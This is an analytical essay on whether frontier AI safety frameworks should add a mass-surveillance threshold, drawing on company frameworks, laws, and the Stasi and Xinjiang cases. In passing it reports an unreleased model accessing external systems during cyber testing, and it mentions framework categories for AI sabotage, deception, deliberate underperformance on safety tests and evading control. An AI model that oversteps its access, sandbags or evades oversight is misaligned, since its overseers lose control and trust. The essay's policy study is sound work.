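# Should frontier AI safety frameworks include a threshold for mass surveillance?

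## What a safety threshold is and what one for surveillance would do

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI company names the dangerous abilities it tests its models for, explains how it tests for them, and sets out the protections it will apply if a model has them. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones in late 2023. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation nonprofit METR, twelve companies, including those two, had a framework by December 2025. Nine of the twelve had set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. These thresholds usually concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. METR does not list helping someone carry out mass surveillance among the threats for any of the twelve.

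A company revising its own framework could decide whether to add a surveillance threshold, but so could a lawmaker or regulator, since the frameworks are no longer purely voluntary. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and explain their thresholds for catastrophic risk. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, companies' frameworks served as a foundation for that law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The list of dangers is also still changing. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, November 2026) reported that a revised bill in the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act, adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself.

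Adding a risk to the list can lead a company to delay or restrict its models. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that an unreleased model called Astra had reached the company's highest threshold for cyberattack ability. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic had earlier limited a powerful model to a handful of organisations, then released a version with added safeguards to the public less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Adding surveillance to the list would mean accepting similar delays and restrictions to guard against it.

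### From threat to safeguard

Companies use different terms, but most frameworks follow the same four steps: a threat model, a capability evaluation, a threshold and a required safeguard. Anthropic's treatment of known biological weapons includes all four.

The threat model describes who might do what harm and how an AI model would help them. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, use a model to make or obtain an existing type of chemical or biological weapon. They then deploy it, with potentially catastrophic damage. Because these people lack know-how, Anthropic needs to test whether a model can supply it.

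The next step is the capability evaluation. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports three automated tests for this threat. One consisted of two long virology tasks in which the model had to plan the acquisition of a pathogen from start to finish. It scored 0.81 and 0.87, and Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. On the second test, a set of virology questions with images, the model scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. The third test was to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus and still get past gene-synthesis companies' screening. The model met all five criteria for only one of ten pathogens, and Anthropic's mark for even "low concern" is all ten. Anthropic plans to retire this test because it doubts that the scores reflect whether the designs would work in a living cell.

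Anthropic also had specialists work with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median score was 2, meaning the model would save an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist. A third chemist gave it 0, meaning it offered nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search.

So deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes judgement as well as test results. Anthropic and OpenAI have each followed a rule of assuming, when in doubt, that it has. Anthropic concedes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 has crossed this threshold, and treats the model as though it had. OpenAI applied its "High" biological safeguards to *ChatGPT agent* without definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

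The last step is to apply safeguards. For Mythos 5.1, these include classifiers (separate programs that check exchanges in real time and block the dangerous ones), exemptions for vetted users, payments to outsiders who find ways around the blocks, and security against theft of the model. The general public gets a more restricted configuration called Claude Fable 5.1.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes this as an "if-then" structure in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). A company can commit to protections against an ability that no model yet has, and delay putting them in place until a model comes close to having it.

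A surveillance threshold would need the same four parts. The threat might be a city government that wants to be able to follow any resident it chooses but has only 200 analysts for its 10,000 cameras. The evaluation would measure how much of the analysts' work a model could take over, and how accurately. The threshold would set the level at which that help became dangerous, and the safeguards might include checks on who the customer is or limits on how much footage an account can process. Unlike the novice in the biological case, a city government already has staff, a budget and probably some surveillance software, which changes what it means for a model to "help".

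### Uplift and the baseline

Uplift is how much more an actor achieves with a model than with the tools it would otherwise have. Those tools, together with the staff and data already available to the actor, make up the baseline, and an uplift figure means little unless that baseline is specified.

Suppose a model can sort 10,000 messages a day by topic. A small police department has one clerk for this work, who sorts 200 a day, so the model would multiply its output by fifty. An intelligence agency already has a program that sorts 10,000 a day with the same error rate. It would gain nothing from the model, unless the model were cheaper or could do something else the program can't. A developer that reported only one of these results would mislead its readers.

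The best experiments on this are in biology. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices hard biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also outperformed experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks that allowed the comparison. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so an uplift study can understate what a model would contribute to someone who knew how to use it or who let it work alone.

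The task matters as much as the baseline. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices work in a real laboratory for eight weeks, again comparing language models with the internet alone. Only four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks, which simulates the production of a virus. That difference is well within chance. The pooled estimate across all tasks was a 1.4-fold improvement with language models, but the interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a modest hindrance to a substantial gain.

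Both experiments used models from around mid-2025, and newer ones are considerably stronger, so the figures are dated. The gap between desk and laboratory work is still relevant to surveillance, because once the cameras are installed and the records are in a database, most of the analysis is desk work. It requires little of the manual skill that the laboratory novices lacked. This is a reason to expect model ability to carry over into practice more readily than it did in the wet lab, though this is only an inference.

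Companies also differ in when they fix the baseline. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline for novice weapon-makers, while Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Other companies use a moving baseline and count only what a new model adds to whatever is already on the market. The Frontier Model Forum sees problems with both approaches. A company with a fixed baseline may end up restricting its model while competitors sell equally capable ones freely. A moving baseline allows "risk creep", in which a series of small steps adds up to a large one. For example, if five successive models each increase what a watcher can do by 10%, the total increase is about 61%, but none of the five would cross a threshold set at a 20% increase per model.

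Either baseline would make a surveillance threshold hard to reach. Software for recognising faces and reading number plates was on sale well before 2021, so a general model that only matched it would provide no uplift under the older of the two fixed dates. A moving baseline also includes every capable open-weight model, which anyone can download and run outside its developer's control.

### What the model can do and what people do with it

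A usage threshold triggers safeguards based on how, where or by whom a model is used, while a capability threshold triggers them based on the model's level of ability. The main table in Anthropic's policy already has a column headed "Capability or usage threshold", and one row covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Both conditions depend on how a model is deployed, so the same model might not meet them in a different setting.

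The distinction matters for surveillance because the underlying abilities are ordinary. A model that can describe what happens in a video is useful to both a warehouse safety officer and a secret police force. A capability threshold would treat the model the same way in both settings, whereas a usage threshold could be limited to cases where a customer connects it to an entire city's cameras. But a usage threshold requires the developer to know what its customers are doing. The developer can test abilities before release, but it can observe usage only afterwards, and may never observe it if the model is open-weight. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, in the passage that METR quotes, calls for companies to define risk tiers by model capabilities and lets them add other measures. Read literally, that would rule out a tier based on usage alone.

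Vision-language models, which come up repeatedly in this debate, take images or video together with text and answer in text. An operator can show one footage of a car park and ask, in plain words, whether anyone climbed the fence. Older video software typically recognises only the events its makers trained it to find.

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as search, code and databases. An agent asked to clean up a messy set of address records might inspect the files, write a program to merge them, notice that half the dates are in the wrong format, and fix the program. It replaces the work of an engineer or a clerk, whereas a vision-language model on its own replaces someone looking at images.

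### Mass surveillance, targeted surveillance and the law

Mass surveillance means collecting and analysing information about a large population without individual suspicion, so that any member can be identified, followed or scored. Targeted surveillance starts with a particular person and a reason to watch them. Detectives who pull footage from twelve cameras to trace a named burglary suspect are doing targeted surveillance. The city is doing mass surveillance if it logs everyone's movements past those cameras and keeps the logs in case they prove useful, even if no one ever looks up most residents.

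Both targeted and mass surveillance can be harmful. In September 2026 Anthropic described operations it had disrupted between January and July, in which state-linked organisations, contractors and spyware vendors used its Claude models to build and run surveillance. Some pursued dissidents and diaspora communities abroad, according to the anoni.net community's *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026). Hunting a single exiled journalist is targeted surveillance, though it may be an outrage, while monitoring a whole diaspora to identify critics is mass surveillance. Anthropic caught these cases through its threat-intelligence work, without a surveillance threshold in its framework. A threshold would therefore be worth including only if it added something to that work, most obviously testing and safeguards before a model goes on sale.

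Mass surveillance can be legal. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, opens with an imagined crackdown on protesters in the United States, in which federal agencies match anonymous social media accounts against bulk datasets to identify their owners. Ball stresses that buying the data and unmasking the account holders are both entirely legal. The scenario is invented and the piece is an argument, but the legal point doesn't depend on the story, because governments write the rules on surveillance and can permit their own programmes. A threshold that covered only unlawful monitoring would leave out surveillance by any state that had made it legal.

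The Frontier Model Forum observes that jurisdictions generally agree about the dangers the frameworks now cover, such as biological weapons, and that international law already applies to some of them. Jurisdictions have no comparable agreement about how closely a government may watch its own residents, so a company that adopted a surveillance threshold would sometimes refuse customers who had broken no law.

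The decision then depends on three questions. The first is whether general-purpose models add much to the surveillance that a well-equipped actor can already carry out. If they add little, a threshold would prevent little. The second is whether a developer can measure that addition before release, accurately enough to tell which models cross the threshold. The third is whether a threshold is the right instrument, given that usage rules, account monitoring and ordinary legislation are also available and would delay fewer models.

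## What current frameworks track, and why

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google list different dangers in their frameworks, and all three have revised their lists. None of the lists includes surveillance. Yet each company has at some point promised, in another document, to limit the use of its AI for surveillance, and Google has since withdrawn its promise. The reasons the companies give for adding or dropping a risk are a fairly good guide to how they would respond to a proposal to add surveillance.

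### OpenAI's three categories and five criteria

In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds. OpenAI rates a model "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and "Critical" if it opens up a new route with no ready precedent. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

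The thresholds for weapons and hacking describe what a model could help an attacker do, but OpenAI's threshold for AI research compares the model with staff. A model is High if it increases what OpenAI's researchers can do, relative to 2024, as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would. A surveillance threshold could similarly be based on how many extra analysts a model is worth to a city with 10,000 cameras and 200 analysts.

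OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. It set this bar high on purpose, and it deals with lesser harms through its other safety work. Severity is also only one of five criteria, which OpenAI based partly on Meta's framework. To qualify for tracking, a risk must be:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
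- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: at least one plausible threat model reaches the level of harm above.
- Net new: with the tools of, say, 2021, the same actor could not have brought about the same outcome as widely or as cheaply.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible measure would remedy it.

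Mass surveillance can count as "net new" if AI makes it much cheaper or puts it within reach of a weaker actor. The outcome itself can be old, as it is here: East Germany watched much of its population with informers and paper files. If AI let a city follow any of its million residents with only 200 analysts, that might count, depending on what the city could already do with 2021 software.

An extremely grave risk can still fail one of the other tests. In the same revision, OpenAI took nuclear and radiological weapons off the tracked list. It explained that much of the knowledge needed to build a working nuclear weapon is secret, so nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting, and that a bomb-maker would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. OpenAI now treats these weapons as a "Research Category", a class of risk for which it promises to develop threat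 models and better measurements but sets no High or Critical threshold. There are four other Research Categories, including a model's ability to underperform deliberately on safety tests.

OpenAI could add surveillance to its framework the same way. This would commit the company to studying the problem, but would not delay any model until the company had something it could measure.

OpenAI's list may change again soon. In August 2026 the company was preparing another version of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

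### Anthropic's four thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (July 8, 2026) has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for novel weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses the second threshold if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only a few hundred.

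Another threshold concerns sabotage by the AI itself. It applies to heavily used systems that have access to sensitive assets and some capacity to act on their own and to deceive. Such a system could do something, unnoticed, that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The last threshold is for AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Anthropic mentions energy, robotics and weapons as examples, but for now it evaluates only AI research, partly because that is easier to assess.

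Of the four, the sabotage threshold is the closest to what a surveillance threshold might look like, because it depends on both capability and usage. Anthropic expects that it may eventually apply to AI inside governments. A surveillance threshold could likewise combine a capability, such as following a person from one camera to the next, with a condition of use, such as access to a whole city's footage.

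It is harder to say whether surveillance is serious enough for Anthropic's policy. Anthropic reserves "catastrophic risk" for the gravest harms that advanced AI might do, and its examples are threats to human existence and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It sets no threshold in deaths or dollars, and it deliberately avoids tying the term to any statute. One could argue that permanent, automated monitoring of a large country's population would destabilise global systems, because it could make a government impossible to remove. One could also argue that this would be a national disaster and not a global one. Anthropic's definition is too loose to decide between these readings, whereas applying OpenAI's figures would quickly give an answer, probably that surveillance does not qualify.

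Anthropic has treated states as potential threats before. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop CBRN weapons (Anthropic 2026, version history). That threshold is no longer listed separately, but Anthropic's recommendations on automated research still ask developers to show that users backed by "top-tier states" would not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm.

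The version history also suggests that adding a row would be procedurally easy. Anthropic has issued nine versions in under three years, some of them to change a single threshold. Since version 3.0, in February 2026, it has separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the industry, because a developer that held back alone might let less careful ones take the lead. The same worry applies to surveillance, since a city that one company turns away can go to another. Under the present format, Anthropic could recommend a strict rule for everyone while committing itself to a more modest one.

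### Google's two levels of harm

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and machine-learning research together with misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions). Its main thresholds are "Critical Capability Levels", which Google defines by identifying the foreseeable paths to severe harm and the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow them.

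Version 3.1 of Google's framework, from April 2026, introduced a lower tier called "Tracked Capability Levels" for harm that is significant but not severe, with proportionately lighter requirements. So far Google has set these levels for CBRN weapons and misalignment, and it may add more. Google could therefore set a threshold for surveillance even if it decided that surveillance would not cause severe harm by its definition, an option that OpenAI's tracked list lacks.

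Google measures how much its models would help someone misuse them against a baseline of a world without generative AI. That baseline would still include conventional face recognition and number-plate readers, which aren't generative AI.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Of the risks the companies have considered, political manipulation is the most similar to surveillance. In both cases the harm tends to build up slowly, the victims are hard to count, and governments are often responsible. OpenAI and Google made opposite decisions about whether to track political manipulation.

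OpenAI's original framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and model autonomy. Version 2 dropped persuasion. OpenAI explained that the framework covers only risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and that persuasion does not fit the criteria. It also argued that many of the problems persuasion raises need society-wide solutions, and pointed to its support for state legislation in Florida and California on the provenance of AI-generated content. OpenAI said it would continue to forbid political campaigning and lobbying with its products, and to investigate influence operations.

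Fortune (2025) reported that outside experts were split over the revised framework as a whole. Some praised its clearer risk categories, while others, including former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, raised concerns. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz opened his critique, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by objecting that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas.

OpenAI's decision follows from its definition, since a campaign that swings an election may kill nobody and cause little measurable economic damage. But OpenAI did not assess persuasion against each of its five criteria separately, so outsiders can't tell whether it failed on severity alone or would also have failed on measurability and speed. That makes it hard to know how much a better test for surveillance would help, because even an excellent test would make no difference if severity is the obstacle.

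Google added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own, and kept it in version 3.1. A model crosses Google's threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, so that one could reasonably expect additional harm on a severe scale. Google warns that the threshold may change substantially, and calls it exploratory because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage.

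Google accepts that manipulation does its damage more slowly than other threats and that society has some defences against it. OpenAI's criteria exclude slow harm that society can remedy from tracking, but Google still tracks manipulation and uses these observations to decide how much protection to require. It recommends the same security against model theft as for its CBRN and cyber thresholds, and argues against anything that would substantially hinder innovation. Surveillance would also do much of its harm gradually, so its chances of being tracked depend heavily on which company is considering it.

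OpenAI has since brought manipulation back in a second framework. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on May 28, 2026, explains how OpenAI complies with new laws, while the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for its own approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, is one of the new framework's four risk categories. OpenAI probably included it because the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to assess this risk.

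OpenAI sets three tiers each for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control, with a description and examples for every tier, but it sets none for manipulation, the new entry. It considers the area too new and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The law therefore put manipulation back on a list, but there is still no level of ability at which OpenAI would have to act. A regulator who only added "surveillance" to a list might well get the same result.

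### Where the companies do restrict surveillance

OpenAI's clearest statement on surveillance is in its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave. The October 27, 2025 edition sets out "red-line principles" for all deployments of its models (OpenAI, 2025). One is that the models should never facilitate certain "critical and high severity harms", including "persecution or mass surveillance", genocide, torture, terrorism, child abuse and the creation of cyber, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe two later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026, that deal largely with teenagers. Neither description mentions a change to the red lines.

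OpenAI's red lines cover things its models must never help with, while its Preparedness Framework covers abilities that OpenAI thinks it must test for in advance because a single failure could do enormous harm. Mass surveillance is a red line alongside biological weapons, but the Preparedness Framework leaves it out. Torture, human trafficking and child abuse are also red lines without a capability threshold.

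The two kinds of commitment work differently in practice. Suppose the city's engineers ask a model to write a program that joins camera logs to address records. The red line prohibits this if the purpose is mass surveillance, but the request looks like ordinary database work, and OpenAI does not define mass surveillance in that passage. Under a threshold, OpenAI would have measured the model's usefulness for such projects before release and decided then what checks to apply to customers with a lot of footage, so the threshold would not depend on recognizing the purpose of each request.

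Outsiders would also find it hard to verify that OpenAI is keeping to a red line. In a March 2026 explanation of the Model Spec, OpenAI says the document includes public commitments that go beyond directly measurable model behaviour, such as the red lines. These commitments also cover its intentions in training and its limits on deployment.

Anthropic restricts surveillance through its usage policy, which binds customers. The September 2025 version forbids them to track a person's location or communications without consent, use Anthropic's models for facial recognition or predictive policing, or score people's trustworthiness or social behaviour without their knowledge or consent. Since 2024, Anthropic has made exceptions for selected government agencies, for example to allow lawful analysis of foreign intelligence. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic says it deals with concerns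 other than catastrophic risk in the usage policy.

Google's history gives the least reason to rely on voluntary promises. In June 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, Google published AI principles. These listed applications it would not pursue, including technology for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". Google never specified which norms it meant. In February 2025 it removed the whole list. In an accompanying blog post, the Google executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security. The revised principles still refer to international law and human rights but no longer single out surveillance.

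Inclusion in a safety framework would have offered limited protection against such a change, as OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework shows. But it would probably have made the change more noticeable. Companies now publish their frameworks partly to satisfy the law, and a company that dropped a threshold would also drop the tests and safeguards attached to it.

### What the laws require

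California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI all affect which risks large developers have to assess. Their lists of risks overlap with the companies' own, but how severe a harm must be to count varies widely.

| Document | Risks listed | Bar for severity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
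| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; sabotage by AI; automated research | No figure; existential threats or destabilised global systems |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; machine-learning research and misalignment | No figure; "severe", with a lower "significant" tier for some risks |
| California's SB 53 | Help with CBRN weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes by AI without human oversight; AI evading control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident |
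| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | CBRN weapons; serious crimes by AI acting without human intervention | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| EU Code of Practice | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; loss of control; any others the developer identifies | No figure; significant impact on the EU market, including through harm to health, safety, security, rights or society |

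New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it along the lines of California's law. Both laws therefore mainly address deaths, injuries and property damage.

OpenAI now uses two definitions of severe harm. The one in its governance framework follows California's and starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so an incident could cause hundreds of times less economic damage than the Preparedness Framework requires and still count. This lower threshold would still cover little of the harm from surveillance. The harm has to come from a single incident, whereas a monitoring programme typically does its damage over years, through thousands of arrests, dismissals and decisions to keep quiet. The harm must also have one of the causes on California's list. If a government used a model to find and kill more than 50 dissidents, the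 killings would not count, because the model would not have helped with a CBRN weapon, acted without human oversight or escaped anyone's control.

European law leaves more room to cover mass surveillance. The EU AI Act defines systemic risk partly by a model's actual or foreseeable negative effects on "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". The Code of Practice applies this definition by requiring signatories always to assess the four risks named in the table and to look for others, taking fundamental rights into account. The Code gives privacy and the protection of personal data as examples. A developer could properly conclude that a model's potential to help monitor a whole population is a systemic risk, and would then have to assess it and decide what level of risk to accept.

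However, the Code initially leaves that judgement to the developer, and OpenAI's governance framework, which is also its public summary for the Code, covers only the four compulsory risks. The AI Act does ban some surveillance practices, such as building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or CCTV. But it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover some of the actors most likely to want mass surveillance systems.

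### Why these risks and not others

None of the three companies explains in its framework why surveillance is missing, so we can only look to the general reasons for tracking some risks and not others. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include all three companies, gives the fullest account of these reasons. It argues that frameworks are most useful for risks with four features: the model adds to the risk beyond what existing tools do, the harm could be severe and widespread, there is a credible path to the harm, and the harm could be instantaneous or irreversible. Most of these features match OpenAI's criteria, but the Forum does not require the risk to be measurable.

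The Forum finds that its members are converging on CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattacks and dangerous autonomous behaviour, and it expects that other domains may join them as evidence and expert opinion develop. By the Forum's reasoning, surveillance would be harder to include because jurisdictions disagree about it. That disagreement may not be decisive, since Google has a threshold for manipulation, and people disagree at least as much about where legitimate political persuasion ends.

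Anthropic gives a more practical reason for its short list, which is to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. Google uses early research to decide which domains are most likely to lead to severe harm, and says it is still looking for others.

Events in 2026 have justified the companies' attention to cyberattacks. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it judged its model Astra to be the first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had tightened the restrictions on its research systems after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. According to eWeek, the company also paused its largest planned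 run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

OpenAI described this level of ability well over a year before a model reached it, and could recognise the level when it arrived. That is strong evidence that cyberattacks belong on the list, but much weaker evidence about what to leave off, because a company that does not test for surveillance will not discover that a model has become dangerously good at it. The better argument for a short list is that testing takes time and scarce specialists, and a company that has just found a Critical model may have neither to spare.

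Other possible explanations are inferred from the pattern of the lists. The companies do not offer them, and nobody has shown that any of them influenced a particular decision.

One explanation is that the companies chose risks that already had a community of experts. Biosecurity and cybersecurity had specialists, government agencies and established ways of testing skill long before anyone needed to test a language model. The Frontier Model Forum mentions both fields when it describes the workshops that developers use to work out threats. People who study surveillance are more often lawyers, journalists and human rights researchers, whose work produces court cases and investigations rather than tests that a developer could run on a model. This could change, since computer scientists have tested video analysis and face recognition for decades, but so far few of them have framed the work as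 a test of how much a general model adds to someone's ability to conduct surveillance.

Another reason is that deaths and financial losses are easy to count. The Forum cites the UK's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage. It also cites the US emergency management agency FEMA, whose broader definition of a catastrophic incident includes severe disruption to "national morale, and/or government functions". OpenAI's definition covers only casualties and financial losses, so it would exclude a society in which everyone was physically safe but too afraid to attend a protest.

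The least comfortable explanation is that a surveillance threshold could cost developers sales to governments. Police forces and intelligence agencies buy tools for analysing video and matching records, whereas hardly any legitimate buyer wants help with a nerve agent. Google's appeal to national security when it dropped its pledge fits this explanation. Anthropic's conduct fits it less well, because the company kept its restriction on mass domestic surveillance through a contract dispute with the Pentagon in 2026, at the risk of losing government business.

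## How population-scale monitoring works and what limits it

A company that decided to track surveillance anyway would first need a threat model that shows where someone trying to monitor a population would run into limits. Such monitoring has six stages: collection, detection, identification, linking, decision and action.

Even a simple system goes through all six steps. In China, people with a grievance against local officials can petition a higher level of government, though the local officials would often prefer that they didn't. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, describes what happens when a blacklisted petitioner books a bus, train or plane ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital. The ticket office records the booking (collection) and the buyer's ID number (identification). Software matches the number to a police watchlist (linking) and flags the journey as sensitive (detection).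 The authorities have decided in advance to stop such journeys (decision), so the system notifies the local police, who send officers to intercept the traveller (action). Xu cites a 2015 interview with a local official in Sichuan. None of this needs artificial intelligence, because every ticket comes with a name and the rule is simple.

The order of the stages can vary. For example, police who start with a name and then search for footage go through several stages in reverse. But each stage has its own bottleneck, so a model that removes one may leave the actor stuck at the next.

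| Stage | Input | Output | Usual bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Streets, phones, purchases, conversations | Footage, messages and records | Equipment, access, legal permission |
| Detection | Footage, messages and records | Items that deserve a closer look | Hours of human attention |
| Identification | A face, number plate, phone or account | A named person | Poor images, or nothing to match them against |
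| Linking | Separate records about people | One file per person, with movements and contacts | Incompatible databases and too few engineers |
| Decision | A file or an alert | A judgement about whether to act | Time to check each case |
| Action | A judgement and a name | A visit, an arrest, a dismissal, a threat | Officers, courts, fear of a backlash |

### The example city

The invented city has 1,000,000 residents, 10,000 cameras and 200 analysts. Each analyst works 8 hours a day and 1,600 hours a year, which makes 320,000 hours a year between them. The cameras run around the clock and produce 87.6 million hours of footage a year. The share that someone watches is therefore:

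(analysts × hours per analyst × feeds watched at once) ÷ (cameras × 8,760)

If each analyst watches one feed, the city's analysts can watch 0.37% of the footage. If each could somehow follow sixteen feeds at once, the share would rise to just under 6%. Watching all of it one feed at a time would take 54,750 analysts, or more than one in twenty of the city's residents. Ball makes the same point about London, where cameras are everywhere but nobody watches most of the footage.

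Suppose the city buys software to do the watching and send alerts to the analysts. If an alert takes 15 minutes to check, the analysts can get through about 3,500 a day, averaged over the year. A rule that flags 1% of residents each day would send them 10,000. The limit would now be checking alerts rather than detection, and the city would have to ignore most of the alerts, act on them unchecked, or find something other than an analyst to check them.

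### The Stasi

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, made up for the shortage of attention by recruiting people. By 1988 it had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, according to BStU, the archive that keeps its files. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reported that historians had previously put the number of informers at 174,000. East Germany had about 16 million inhabitants. At the same ratio, the example city would have about 5,700 full-time staff and 11,800 informers instead of its 200 analysts. These figures somewhat overstate the number of watchers, since the Stasi also spied abroad, guarded buildings and ran criminal investigations.

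Much of this work was reading, as the Stasi's mail surveillance shows. Stasi employees in postal uniforms sat in concealed rooms in the country's 15 letter-sorting offices and filtered all the mail against set criteria, according to the archive's online collection, the Stasi-Mediathek. From the 1970s they increasingly had machines to open and reseal envelopes, which sped up the handling, but people still had to read the letters.

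In December 1961, a colonel in the ministry complained that it was still not controlling everything sufficiently, particularly the economy, according to the historian Helge Heidemeyer in *Staatssicherheit*, a reader edited by Münkel (2015). The ministry kept growing for decades afterwards.

Xu argues that modern dictatorships seldom copy the Stasi because in-person surveillance damages social trust and economic growth, and because a large bureaucracy of human agents may itself threaten the dictator. If Xu is right, replacing those agents with software saves their wages and also removes people who might leak information, refuse orders or switch sides.

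### Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) is one of the main systems the authorities use for mass surveillance in Xinjiang, a region of north-western China with 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (May 2019) gives the most detailed account of it. By credible estimates, the government was then holding up to a million people in "political education" camps.

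Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app through which officials send information to the IJOP and receive assignments from it. Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse-engineered the app to identify its forms, menus and alerts. The copy dated from November 2017, five years before the release of ChatGPT, so it is good evidence of what a determined state could do without general-purpose models. The investigators had no password and never connected to the servers, so they could see what information officials had to enter but not how the central system processed it.

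The IJOP collected an enormous amount of data from cameras, checkpoints, petrol stations, electricity records and devices that pick up the identifying codes of nearby phones and computers. Officials added what they learned on home visits and in the street, including people's height, blood type and car colour.

People were fairly easy to identify because the state had made it hard to be anonymous. Drivers had to swipe an ID card to buy petrol, and equipment at some checkpoints logged the codes of people's phones without their knowledge. The system linked this information to each person's national ID number. An official could look someone up by name, address or household utility number, and open a full profile with a superior's approval. The system also linked people to one another, so officials might investigate someone because a relative had a new phone number or had gone abroad.

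Detection was much cruder. Human Rights Watch found that much of the system appeared to run on if-then rules, although Chinese authorities advertised it as sophisticated. For example, if the person driving a car was not its registered owner, the system prompted an official to investigate. Other triggers included a phone that had dropped off the network, a trip abroad that had lasted "too long", and unusually high electricity use.

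Rules like these produce a lot of false alarms, which people had to sort out. The software could detect that a household was using too much electricity but not the reason, so an official had to visit, ask why, and choose an explanation from a menu. The options included new appliances, renovation work, being a farmer, and no explanation, which counted as suspicious. The official also had to say whether the police should investigate further.

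At the action stage, the code listed three responses to a person matched at a checkpoint: collect information, hold the person for questioning, or arrest them immediately. Some consequences were less drastic. One man, whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim, set off an alarm at the entrance to a shopping mall about a week after the police had released him from detention. Officers told him to keep away from public places and explained that "they update the list every day".

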